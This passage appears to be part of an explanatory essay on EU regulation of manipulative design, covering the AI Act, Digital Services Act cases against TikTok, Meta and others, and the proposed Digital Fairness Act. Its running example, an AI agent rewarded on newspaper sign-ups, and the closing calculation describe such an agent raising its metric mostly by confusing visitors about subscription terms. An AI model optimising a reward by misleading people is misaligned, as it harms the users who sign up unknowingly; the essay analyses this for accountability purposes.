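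The AI Act is the hardest to apply. Its ban covers techniques that have the effect of seriously distorting people's behavior, even if that wasn't the objective. But it also describes manipulative and deceptive techniques as purposeful, and it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. It is unclear whose purpose counts when an automated search found the technique. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers one possible answer for the agent itself. It proves, under its formal definition of intention, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward. An agent rewarded on sign-ups could therefore intend to confuse visitors, but not if its reward excluded the effect of confusion on sign-ups. Courts don't have to use this definition, and an unwanted newspaper subscription may not be significant harm anyway.

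Recent enforcement has focused on systemic risk. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission faulted the company for not properly assessing how these features affect health and for offering screen-time tools that people could easily dismiss. By this reasoning, a platform could hardly defend a harmful feature by saying it had won an A/B test, because the platform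 has a duty to look for the harm.

The Commission also opened proceedings against the online shop Shein that month, partly over points that reward people for using the app. Isola (2026) reports the case in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* and argues that addictive design is a property of a whole service organized around maximizing engagement. That description suits a product shaped by thousands of tests, where no single feature may look bad. In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In November it told TikTok to change its main feed over a "rabbit hole effect", and TikTok rejected those findings too (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can contest,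 though they can lead to fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The first fine under the act, £104 million, went to X in December 2025.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the 2005 directive. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. According to The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), the act would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate people into decisions they would not otherwise make, along with a list of specific practices that would be banned in all circumstances. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the list includes false claims that a product is running out and buttons that shame people for declining. An inspector can check whether a product is running out without asking who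 wrote the claim or why. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* explains that free trials could turn into paid subscriptions only if the customer actively confirmed.

The draft also treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The ban could therefore apply to designs that keep people scrolling as well as to those that make them buy. For features such as autoplay, however, the proposal mainly gives adults a way to switch them off. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an "off" switch places the responsibility on users when the apps' design undermines their choice (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, The Brussels Times). A company could also test where to put the switch and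 find the places where fewer people use it. The draft's ban on interface designs that undermine its digital rules should cover a switch that people can't find.

If a design isn't on the list, a regulator has to show that it deceived or manipulated people. The company's own A/B test can provide part of the evidence, because a difference in sign-ups shows that the design changed some people's decisions, though not whether it misled them. The company holds those results, and DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends that sellers should have to prove their designs don't exploit consumers. Mozilla's *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025) recommends a similar shift in the burden of proof, and that the law cover AI agents that steer people toward outcomes they didn't freely choose.

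The newspaper could get the other half of the proof by asking new subscribers what they will pay and when the subscription renews. Suppose 90% of those who joined on the old page answer correctly, and 75% of those who joined on the new one. Then the share of visitors who subscribe knowing the terms rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%, while the share who subscribe without knowing them tripled, from 0.6% to 1.9%. About 1.3 points of the agent's 1.5-point gain would come from people who didn't know what they had agreed to, whether or not anyone planned it.
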